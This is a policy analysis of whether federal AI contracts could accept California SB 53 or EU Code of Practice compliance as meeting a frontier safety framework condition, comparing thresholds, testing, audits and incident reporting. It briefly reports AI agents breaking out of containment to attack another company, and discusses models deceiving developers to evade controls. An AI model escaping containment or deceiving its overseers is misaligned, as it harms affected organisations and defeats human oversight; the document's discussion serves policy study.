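# Accepting California SB 53 or EU Code of Practice compliance as satisfying federal AI contract conditions

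## The proposal and the three sets of rules it would connect

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable AI models. California has required the largest developers to publish one since 1 January 2026. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) also commit to writing one. The United States government buys AI systems from many of the same companies and could make a framework a condition of its contracts. It would then have to either write its own specification or accept what a vendor already does for California or the EU.

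Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant for its caseworkers and will only award the contract to a vendor with a safety framework. One bidder earns several billion dollars a year from very large models. It already publishes a framework on its website because SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires it. It also signed the EU Code of Practice in 2025 and keeps a framework for the European Commission. The agency can require this bidder to write a third document, or it can state in the solicitation that a vendor meets the condition if it complies with SB 53 or has signed the Code's safety chapter. There is no confirmed example of a federal contract with such a provision.

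The legal effect of that sentence is deemed compliance, which means that meeting one set of requirements counts as meeting another. The wording that creates this effect and sets its limits is an acceptance clause. Federal contracting already has small acceptance clauses. In September 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of much of the government, adopted a contract clause for large language models. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes an acceptance provision within it. A vendor whose system is authorized under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services, can meet the clause's incident-notice duty with reports it already files under other federal cybersecurity rules. The reports must contain substantially the same information, and the contracting officer must get them at the same time. SB 53 also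 has an acceptance provision, which lets federal incident-reporting rules stand in for California's.

The obvious reason to accept SB 53 or EU Code of Practice compliance in federal contracts is to save vendors from doing the same safety-framework work twice. GSA is at least receptive to that kind of argument. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the agency was working to "reduce duplicative compliance burdens", though the remark was about the language-model clause, not safety frameworks. Few contracting offices have people who can judge a company's tests for bioweapons assistance, so agencies could also rely partly on the regulator behind a borrowed standard. How much this would help depends on what the borrowed rules require and what anyone checks.

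### SB 53 in outline

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These definitions and the duties below come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute in a database of AI laws.

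Only the large developers must write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds and the security of model weights. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. Each must also report critical safety incidents to Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send Cal OES summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

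"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evading its developer's or user's control. An agency may care about an assistant that gives caseworkers wrong answers about benefits, but that problem falls well outside the definition.

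The Attorney General enforces the law through civil actions, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a company just over the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is about 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest developers it is negligible. The legislature also left out the annual independent audits that SB 1047, the predecessor bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required. No state official has to approve a framework before a company publishes it, and California issues no certificate of compliance that a contracting officer could put in the file. So a company "in compliance with SB 53" has written a framework that addresses the listed matters and has kept to it, and the evidence for this will mostly be the company's own statements. Those statements may still be useful to an agency, since the statute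 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, with a defence for reasonable statements made in good faith.

### The EU Code in outline

The Code is based on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. Article 53 of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. Article 56 provides for codes of practice that detail how providers can meet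 the duties in both articles.

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and concern all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only providers of models with systemic risk. It is the only chapter that contains the framework, and so the only one that bears much on the federal proposal.

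Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply, while other companies have to satisfy the Commission by other adequate means. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta had refused in July, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security. A federal clause that accepted "signatories of the EU Code" without naming a chapter would therefore leave xAI's position unclear, and Meta would have to rely on SB 53 or whatever alternative the agency offered.

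A signature alone establishes little, because signing is only a promise to adhere to the Code. According to the Code's statement of objectives, even adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the EU AI Act. A US agency that accepted a signature as sufficient would therefore give the Code more weight than the EU does.

The Act has stronger enforcement than SB 53, at least on paper. Its duties on general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

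### How a requirement gets into a federal contract

A federal condition is a requirement that a vendor must meet to win or keep a federal contract. Congress can create one by statute. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for purchasing by executive agencies, turns statutes and presidential orders into standard clauses. Agencies add their own supplements to the FAR, such as the General Services Administration Acquisition Regulation (GSAR). A contracting officer can also agree on specific terms for a single contract, within the limits of the regulations.

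An agency that wants to change its contract rules quickly uses a class deviation, which replaces the published regulation for a whole class of contracts without waiting for a formal rulemaking. Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, approved a series of them in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*. Under the memorandum, a deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the GSAR. Contracting officers may use it before its effective date, and they may add it to existing contracts if the contractor gets appropriate consideration. Rulemaking with public comment comes afterwards. The FAR Council is rewriting the FAR in the same order. Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* describes a first phase of model deviations and a second, now under way, of proposed rules.

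The White House can start changing federal AI contract conditions without Congress. In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which bars federal agencies from buying language models that don't meet two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then issued Memorandum M-26-04 in December to implement the order. According to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), the memorandum requires vendors to tell agencies how their models are built, trained and modified, and it gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to revise their procurement policies. The last step, adding the requirements to contracts, can be very quick. When the General Services Administration (GSA) used a class deviation to add a different order, Executive Order 14398, to its contracts under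 the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the change took effect immediately.

A framework condition, with or without an acceptance clause, could be adopted by any of these routes, though the fast ones are also the easiest to undo. Two rules in the Koses memorandum would make it harder to draft. The first is an instruction to minimize regulations that have no basis in statute or executive order, are not essential to sound procurement, and do not match the model FAR language. A GSA official who wanted a framework condition would have to justify it against that instruction, and a borrowed standard is perhaps easier to defend than a new one. The second rule bars requiring certifications from vendors unless federal law specifically allows it. This complicates the simplest form of acceptance, a signed line certifying that the vendor complies with SB 53.

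### The GSA clause

The federal text closest to the proposal is GSAR 552.239-7001, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have covered contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" generally. In June, GSA put a narrower version out for comment in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026). It issued the final clause as a class deviation on 28 September.

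GSA's AI contract clause took effect on 19 October 2026. According to MeriTalk, it applies to new GSA solicitations from that date and to the resulting contracts, and contracting officers may add it to earlier ones. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule, the standing catalogue from which agencies order commercial products, through a refresh on 6 November.

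The clause applies when the government is buying a system in which a language model is a material feature and government data will go directly into the model or come out of it. It does not apply if the vendor only uses a model in its own back office, or if the model is incidental to the product. Computing power and revenue are not part of the test, so the clause covers a small company with a modest chatbot even though SB 53 does not. An acceptance clause would not help such a company.

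Most of the duties concern data. Vendors may not use government data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorizes it. MeriTalk adds that they must separate the data from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and keep it on agreed premises, in FedRAMP-authorized services, or somewhere else with the contracting officer's consent. Vendors must also give the government commercially reasonable means of human oversight and intervention, and disclose changes made to a model for foreign governments. Other duties concern notice. The deadlines below come from Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), except the seven-day one, which Will reports.

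| Event | Deadline for telling the government |
|---|---|
| Material change, such as adding or replacing a model | 30 calendar days beforehand |
| Change that materially weakens safety guardrails, increases bias or degrades performance | 7 calendar days |
| Model provider retires a model | 5 business days after the provider's notice |
| Material violation of the clause | 72 hours after actual knowledge |
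| Security incident that may affect government data | 72 hours after discovery, then daily updates |

The vendor that signs the contract is often a different company from the one that trained the model. Legal 500 stresses that a contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause even when it has no control over the underlying model. The clause also makes contractors pass its requirements down to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying or operating the system. SB 53 and the Code's safety chapter put their framework duties on the developer. In the caseworker example, the bidder was also the developer. If a systems integrator had bid with another company's model, the acceptance clause would have had to specify whose compliance counted, and the integrator would have needed a way to learn if the developer stopped complying.

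### No federal clause yet requires a framework

The GSA clause does not require a vendor to write, publish or follow a frontier safety framework. The nearest provisions are the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails and the government's right, quoted by Will (2026) in *'Hallelujah'*, to run automated assessments of a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors of its choosing. An agency learns from the notice that a guardrail has become weaker, but a vendor can give that notice without having set out which risks the guardrail was for. Under the right to assess, the government does the testing. Vendors must also hand over some documentation on request, but Will ties that duty to the unbiased-AI principles, and the disclosures under M-26-04 serve the same policy. An agency could learn a good deal about a model and still have no account of how the developer would handle a model that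 could help build a weapon.

No other federal contract clause in force is known to require a framework either, though one of the many contracts that are never made public may do so. The proposal therefore needs two separate decisions, one by the government to create such a requirement and another to accept compliance with SB 53 or the EU Code as meeting it. Adding an acceptance clause to the current GSA clause would have no effect, because that clause does not require a framework.

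Even if both decisions went the proposal's way, the arrangement could still fail because SB 53 is a weak benchmark. It requires a company to describe its approach to the listed matters and follow that description, but it does not set the level of risk at which the company must stop. A company with a cautious framework and one with a permissive framework can therefore both comply. Under an acceptance clause, both would also meet the federal condition, and the agency would have endorsed two different standards without choosing either.

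The benchmark can also change after the agency has accepted it. Under SB 53 a developer may change its own framework at any time, provided that it publishes and justifies any material change within 30 days. The law may change too, since from 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions that decide who is covered. The Commission can revise the Code, or European standards can take over its role. Under GSA's drafting rules, according to the Koses memorandum, a GSAR citation to a statute, an executive order or certain other federal documents includes all later amendments unless the text provides otherwise. If "statute" there includes state statutes, a bare reference to SB 53 would probably include California's later amendments. The list does not include voluntary European codes, so a drafter who wanted to fix the version of either text,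 or wanted the reference to the Code to include later revisions, would have to write that into the clause.

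## What SB 53 and the EU Code require, compared with what a federal buyer needs

No federal framework condition is known to be in force, so this comparison uses the invented example below, which is not taken from any statute, bill or solicitation. Parts 1 to 6 cover subjects found in both SB 53 and the Code's Safety and Security chapter, and word them as duties to act. Parts 7 to 9 are duties to the agency that buys the model.

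1. Risk thresholds: the vendor sets measurable levels of dangerous capability for its models.
2. Testing before release: the vendor tests each model against those levels before the agency receives it.
3. Mitigations: the vendor adds safeguards when a model reaches a level, and withholds the model if they are not enough.
4. Security of model weights: the vendor protects the weights against named kinds of attacker.
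5. Internal use: the vendor assesses and limits the risks of using its own models in-house, including before release.
6. Independent assessment: an organisation outside the vendor's control checks the testing.
7. Incident notice: the vendor tells the buying agency about a serious safety incident within 72 hours.
8. Framework changes: the vendor tells the agency 30 days before it weakens its framework.
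9. Access to evidence: the agency may read the unredacted framework and the test results behind it.

The 72-hour and 30-day periods come from the GSA clause, where they are the deadlines for security incidents and material changes, respectively. Someone drafting actual terms might well choose different periods.

In the table, "outcome" means the company must do or achieve the thing, and "description" means it only has to explain its approach. "Silent" means the text gives the buying agency nothing on the point. The SB 53 column is based on AGORA's copy of the statute, and the EU column on the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

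| Element | SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk thresholds | Description | Outcome: measurable tiers, which the company sets |
| 2. Testing before release | Description, plus a published summary of any assessments | Outcome: full assessment before the model goes on the EU market |
| 3. Mitigations | Description | Outcome: the company proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable |
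| 4. Security of weights | Description | Outcome: protection that meets a stated security goal |
| 5. Internal use | Description, plus regular summaries to Cal OES | Outcome, but the main report is due only at market release |
| 6. Independent assessment | Description, plus disclosure of how far outsiders took part | Outcome, with exceptions |
| 7. Incident notice to the agency | Silent: reports go to Cal OES | Silent: reports go to the EU AI Office |
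| 8. Notice of framework changes | Silent on buyers: publication within 30 days | Silent on buyers: AI Office told within 5 business days |
| 9. Access to evidence | Silent | Silent on buyers: the AI Office has access |

SB 53 requires a little more than description, because a large developer must follow whatever it describes in its framework until it changes the text, though it still chooses what to commit to.

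### Thresholds, testing and mitigations

A framework under SB 53 must describe how the developer defines thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, assesses its models against them, applies mitigations based on the results, and reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy a model. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* (2026) gives the statute two points out of five for safety because it does not define an adequate assessment, prescribe any tests, or prohibit the release of a model that fails the developer's own tests. However, releasing a model that fails does break the law if the developer's framework rules it out, though there is nothing to enforce if the framework is vague about failed tests.

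The Code is much closer to the specimen. It specifies four risks that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people on a large scale. For each risk, the signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above anything the model has reached. The signatory must fully assess the model before putting it on the EU market, and must include a safety margin for problems such as tests that missed some of the model's capabilities. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards, and assess it again.

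The results go into a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify the decision to proceed and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include all evaluation results that bear on the risks and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. An agency with even one competent evaluator could learn a good deal from this report.

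The company still decides where the tiers lie and how much risk is acceptable. Two signatories that accept different levels of risk could therefore both follow the Code, much as two developers with very different frameworks can both comply with SB 53. However, a signatory must defend its choice in writing to a regulator that can question it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. That seems right for the process the Code requires but too generous for safety, because the Code does not set a minimum level of safety.

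### Weight security and internal use

SB 53 requires developers to describe the cybersecurity practices that protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer, but it sets no minimum standard for that protection. The Code requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they are defending against, which must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the latter as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation and start with no access to the target. A defence agency would probably worry more about foreign intelligence services. The Code covers those only through the phrase "other expected threat actors", so companies largely decide for themselves whether to plan for them. The Code's security commitment also does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights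 anyone can already download.

SB 53 is stronger than the Code on reporting internal use, because large developers must regularly send summaries to Cal OES. Under SB 53, a developer's framework must also cover the risk of a model getting around oversight inside the company. The Code requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, and "use" includes the signatory's own use, but the Model Report is due only when the model goes on the market. A company could therefore run a powerful model in-house for months before the AI Office received a report on it.

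### Independent assessment

A developer can comply with SB 53 without any outside assessment. Its framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its transparency report must disclose the extent of their involvement, but the developer can report that there was none. Legislators added a requirement for a third-party evaluator to the bill in July 2025 and removed it before the final text, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine frontier AI frameworks.

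The Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless, as CSIS notes, the model is similar to one already considered safe or the signatory cannot find adequate experts. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the safe reference if the signatory knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A new model qualifies as similar if it scores no higher on suitable benchmarks, raises no materially different risk scenario, and does not differ in any way likely to increase the risk materially. A signatory that uses no outside evaluator must justify this in the Model Report, so a federal buyer could at least ask to see the reasons.

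Outside evaluators may also not be fully independent of the companies they evaluate. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial dependence on the company, and evaluators in the United States often do not appear to meet that definition. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used credits paid for by OpenAI to investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), a METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

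California has started to address this. In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will certify independent verification organisations by 2028, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors. He has ordered state agencies to speed up both. Neither law requires an audit for SB 53 compliance, so a federal agency that accepted SB 53 compliance today would have to ask for part 6 separately.

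### What the agency would learn, and when

Both texts produce a steady flow of documents, but neither sends any of them to a customer.

| Document | Deadline | Recipient | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework | Material changes within 30 days | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 transparency report | Before or at deployment | Developer's website | Yes, with redactions |
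| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Cal OES | No |
| SB 53 critical incident report | 15 days after discovery | Cal OES | No, but anonymized yearly summaries from 2027 |
| SB 53 disclosure of imminent danger to life | 24 hours | An appropriate authority | Not specified |
| EU framework | 5 business days after the company approves it | AI Office, unredacted | Summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
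| EU Model Report | By market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Summary, on the same test |
| EU serious incident report | 2 to 15 days, by type of harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No |
| EU detailed technical documentation | On request, kept for at least 10 years | AI Office | No |

California exempts the incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law. Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the federal government after weighing trade secrets and security, but they don't have to. Any report they pass on might reach a different department from the one using the model. In the EU, the AI Office must keep what signatories send it confidential under Article 78 of the AI Act.

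The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows why the definition of an incident matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked into the company in July 2026. SB 53 counts an event as a critical safety incident if it involves death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates want a lower threshold so that the law covers more incidents like the recent hackings. The article doesn't mention the deception category, which requires no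 injury and might have covered the July attack, depending on what the agents did to OpenAI's monitoring.

Under the Code, a cyberattack that a signatory's model led to counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and the signatory must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. None of these reports would go to a US agency that was using the same model. GSA's 72-hour reporting duty would apply only if the incident might affect government data.

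California may tighten its rule. In November, an expert panel that Newsom convened recommended shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The panel also wants disclosure of loss-of-control scenarios, the Los Angeles Times reports. Legislators could introduce bills on 7 December at the earliest.

A buyer would also learn late about changes to a framework. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken a safeguard and wait up to 30 days to publish the new text, and the agency would have to check the website to notice. The Code requires developers to send the AI Office the new version within five business days, with a log explaining what changed and why. It also requires the framework to remain at least "state-of-the-art", which should rule out some kinds of weakening.

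If a contract clause only accepted SB 53 or Code compliance, the EU's AI Office would hold the full framework and test results for a model, while the US agency using that model would have the public summary. An agency could fix this fairly easily because the documents already exist. SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. In Europe, the duty of confidentiality falls on the AI Office, so the company can presumably show its own report to anyone. The clause could require the vendor to let the agency read the unredacted copy it keeps under SB 53 or the one it sent to the AI Office.

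### Versions, vendors and risks that fall outside

Federal agencies often buy versions of a model that no one else gets. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party for use, which presumably includes an agency. A new frontier model built only for the government would therefore need a public transparency report, though the developer could redact it for national security. It is less clear whether a version fine-tuned for one agency would need a new report. SB 53 requires one only for a "substantially modified" model, and the developer's own framework describes how it decides when a modification is substantial enough. A company might remove some refusals so that a defence customer can ask about weapons, and conclude that no new report is due. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the developer's framework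 need not cover what the agency itself will do with the model.

The Code's reporting duties apply to models on the EU market, and a version sold only to a US agency is not on that market. But the Code's glossary defines "model" to cover all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. If a model is also sold in Europe, the signatory must therefore arguably assess its US government version too. The AI Office might still learn little about that version, because the signatory may redact its Model Report where national security laws require it. A federal clause could avoid this uncertainty by applying each duty to the version that the agency receives.

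Both texts generally put the framework duty on the developer rather than the integrator, but SB 53 is unclear about integrators that fine-tune. The count toward 10^26 operations includes the original training run, so on one reading, a company that fine-tunes a frontier model becomes a frontier developer, however little computing it adds, and would also need a framework if it had enough revenue. A narrower reading is possible, and an agency would be unwise to base a contract on either. In the EU, fine-tuners have only light transparency obligations, according to CSIS. The original developer's tests describe the model before the integrator changed it. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026), advises companies to review their contracts with AI developers for safety and reporting obligations. An integrator would need such terms before it could promise an agency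 anything about the model.

It is also hard to know which vendors SB 53 covers. CSIS cites Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute, which in May 2026 listed three models above 10^26 operations (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that in practice SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. That count is probably too low, since none of the three models dates from 2026 and the figures are outside estimates. In the same passage, CSIS gives the law's start as January 2027, a year late, so its analysis deserves some caution. Even so, a contracting officer would mostly have to take the vendor's word for whether the law applied to it. The legislature seems aware of the problem, since it told the Department of Technology to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

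A vendor below the thresholds may still sell a dangerous model. Governor Newsom argued when he vetoed SB 1047 that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so. The AI Office can designate a model below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk. California has no equivalent power, so a federal agency would have to write its own terms for a model such as a small biology model.

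The wrong answers about benefits that fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would probably fall outside the Code's definition of systemic risk too. The Code is broader, since signatories must look beyond its four specified risks for others, such as discrimination and threats to privacy or democratic processes. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities and have a significant impact on the EU market. The Code treats bias, invented information and unreliable performance as possible sources of such a risk, but one agency's assistant is unlikely to have an impact that large. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) describes a similar worry in a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, which notes that industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk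 and may miss harms to civil rights. Complying with either text cannot replace the agency's ordinary checks on whether a product works and treats people fairly.

### What a signature proves

The Code compares well with SB 53 in the table, but only for a provider that follows it. According to the European Commission's page on the Code, a provider becomes a signatory by filling in a form and emailing it to the AI Office. The AI Office does not first have to find that the provider meets any of the commitments. The signature also applies to the provider, not to the particular model the agency is buying. The list of signatories would not show whether a provider had filed a thorough report on last year's model but was late with this year's, or had used the similarity exception to skip outside evaluation.

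An agency that wants evidence of compliance could ask for records that the Code already requires companies to produce. The most useful may be the framework assessment, which a signatory must carry out at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is failing. The assessment must record any instances in which the company did not follow its framework, and why. The agency could also ask for the Model Report on the model it is buying, and for the date on which the AI Office received it. A vendor might refuse to share some of this, but the agency would learn more from that refusal than from the vendor's signature on the Code.

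### How far the rules converge

A single acceptance clause for both texts makes most sense if they require roughly the same thing, and CSIS finds that they do, up to a point. Its analysis runs to June 2026 and covers six state bills, the Code's safety chapter, the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine include a safety framework, its publication in some form, risk assessment, and risk mitigation, and nearly all also require security measures. CSIS describes this as convergence on how to govern a model.

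It finds much less agreement on what to govern. The frameworks differ on which companies have duties, how large a model must be to be covered, which risks count and how severe a catastrophe must be. The EU covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. The frameworks also disagree on third-party evaluation, which Illinois has made mandatory and California has not.

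This supports accepting the same document for several purposes. A company that has written a framework for California has written something on most of the subjects that the Code covers, and vice versa. But two frameworks can have the same headings and very different contents, and CSIS compared the rules, not what companies wrote under them. CSIS attributes the convergence to the same small group of companies, academics and civil society organisations taking part in all the processes at once. Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the working groups that wrote the Code's safety chapter. Because the same people contributed to many of the nine texts, the texts' agreement is weaker evidence that the shared measures are adequate. CSIS calls the most accepted measures the minimum common denominator.

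### Is SB 53 too weak to borrow?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that the California law lacks verification, minimum standards, a way to update itself and emergency powers. ARI was writing about a federal statute, so some of its objections carry less weight against a purchasing condition, though one arguably carries more.

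The verification objection holds up well against the text of SB 53. ARI says that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Cal OES must review incident reports, but the statute does not require it to check whether companies follow their frameworks. The whistleblower provisions are fairly strong, and one could help a federal buyer. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who tell a federal authority about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But an agency cannot plan its purchases around tips. In November 2026, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The suit, which may rest on state law other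 than SB 53, came four months after the Hugging Face attack, roughly the pattern ARI predicted.

ARI slightly overstates its case on standards. It says that nothing in SB 53 stops a company from declaring that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it thinks them unimportant. But the statute defines a framework as documented protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a page dismissing those risks would arguably not qualify. ARI also says that a company that finds a substantial catastrophic risk in a deployed system has no duty to mitigate it. The statute itself imposes no such duty, but a company that has promised mitigation in its framework must carry it out for as long as the promise stands. SB 53 is still an inadequate benchmark, because a company could comply with a thin but genuine framework.

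The updating objection is weaker for contracts. ARI worries that Congress would freeze SB 53's definitions into a law that takes years to amend, but GSA can rewrite a contract clause by class deviation, and it could add requirements whenever it found SB 53's inadequate. California's own agencies, by contrast, have little power to update the statute. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General change the key definitions by regulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, but the final text provides only for recommendations to the legislature.

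Contracts help less in an emergency. An agency can stop using a dangerous model, but the model would keep running for everyone else, and SB 53 gives no one the power to order a developer to stop or withdraw it. Newsom's panel has recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to act. If that became law, California could shut down a model that a federal agency depended on, and an acceptance clause would need to provide for that.

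The fullest defence of the Californian approach is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) begin from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while waiting may leave society exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies have most of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then check their claims. The authors describe the law as a critical first step that should not be the last. Some of them have a stake in the approach. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the state report that first set it out and now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at Cal OES.

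On standards, this is a good answer to ARI, because a legislature cannot sensibly mandate a level of safety that no one knows how to measure. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the severe-risk evaluations, comparable reports, audits and procurement gate in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework all rely on methods that do not yet exist. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* takes a more deregulatory position but also defends SB 53, arguing that disclosure leaves room to experiment that rigid technical requirements would not. If these arguments are right, an agency that insisted on its own detailed safety standard might end up with a worse one than the vendors' frameworks already contain.

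The answer is weaker on verification, because California currently relies mostly on trust and does little verifying. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the source of the phrase "trust but verify", supports ARI's position. In a passage that ARI quotes, it warns that transparency alone is insufficient and calls independent verification necessary. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California must strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, said in February 2026 that it would make a good national standard, but he also predicted that audit provisions could return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

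The Carnegie paper differs from ARI less on what SB 53 lacks than on how soon it matters. It may be reasonable for a legislature to spend a few years gathering evidence before it sets standards. But a contracting officer has to decide about one model this year, and evidence that will improve policy in 2029 is little help with that decision. The officer can accept the SB 53 framework as the written document and make independent assessment and access to the test results separate terms of the contract, an option California's legislature did not take.

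## How an acceptance clause works and what the law allows

SB 53 already contains an acceptance clause, but it works in the opposite direction from the federal proposal. It lets the state treat a developer's compliance with a federal rule as compliance with California's requirement that developers report safety incidents. A federal agency that wanted to accept SB 53 compliance could reuse much of the wording.

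### California's provision for federal rules

The provision is Section 22757.13(h) to (j) of California's Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces as codified. It lets Cal OES adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The document's standards for reporting critical safety incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and its purpose must be to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. Cal OES doesn't have to designate a document that meets both conditions. It can designate a document only by regulation, which in California normally requires public notice and comment, so it cannot quietly accept a federal rule for one company.

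A designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply through the federal document. The developer is then deemed in compliance with the incident-reporting section "to the extent that" it meets the federal standard, so meeting part of the standard counts as compliance for that part. Whichever federal rule it chooses, the developer must still publish a framework and a transparency report, because those duties are in a different section.

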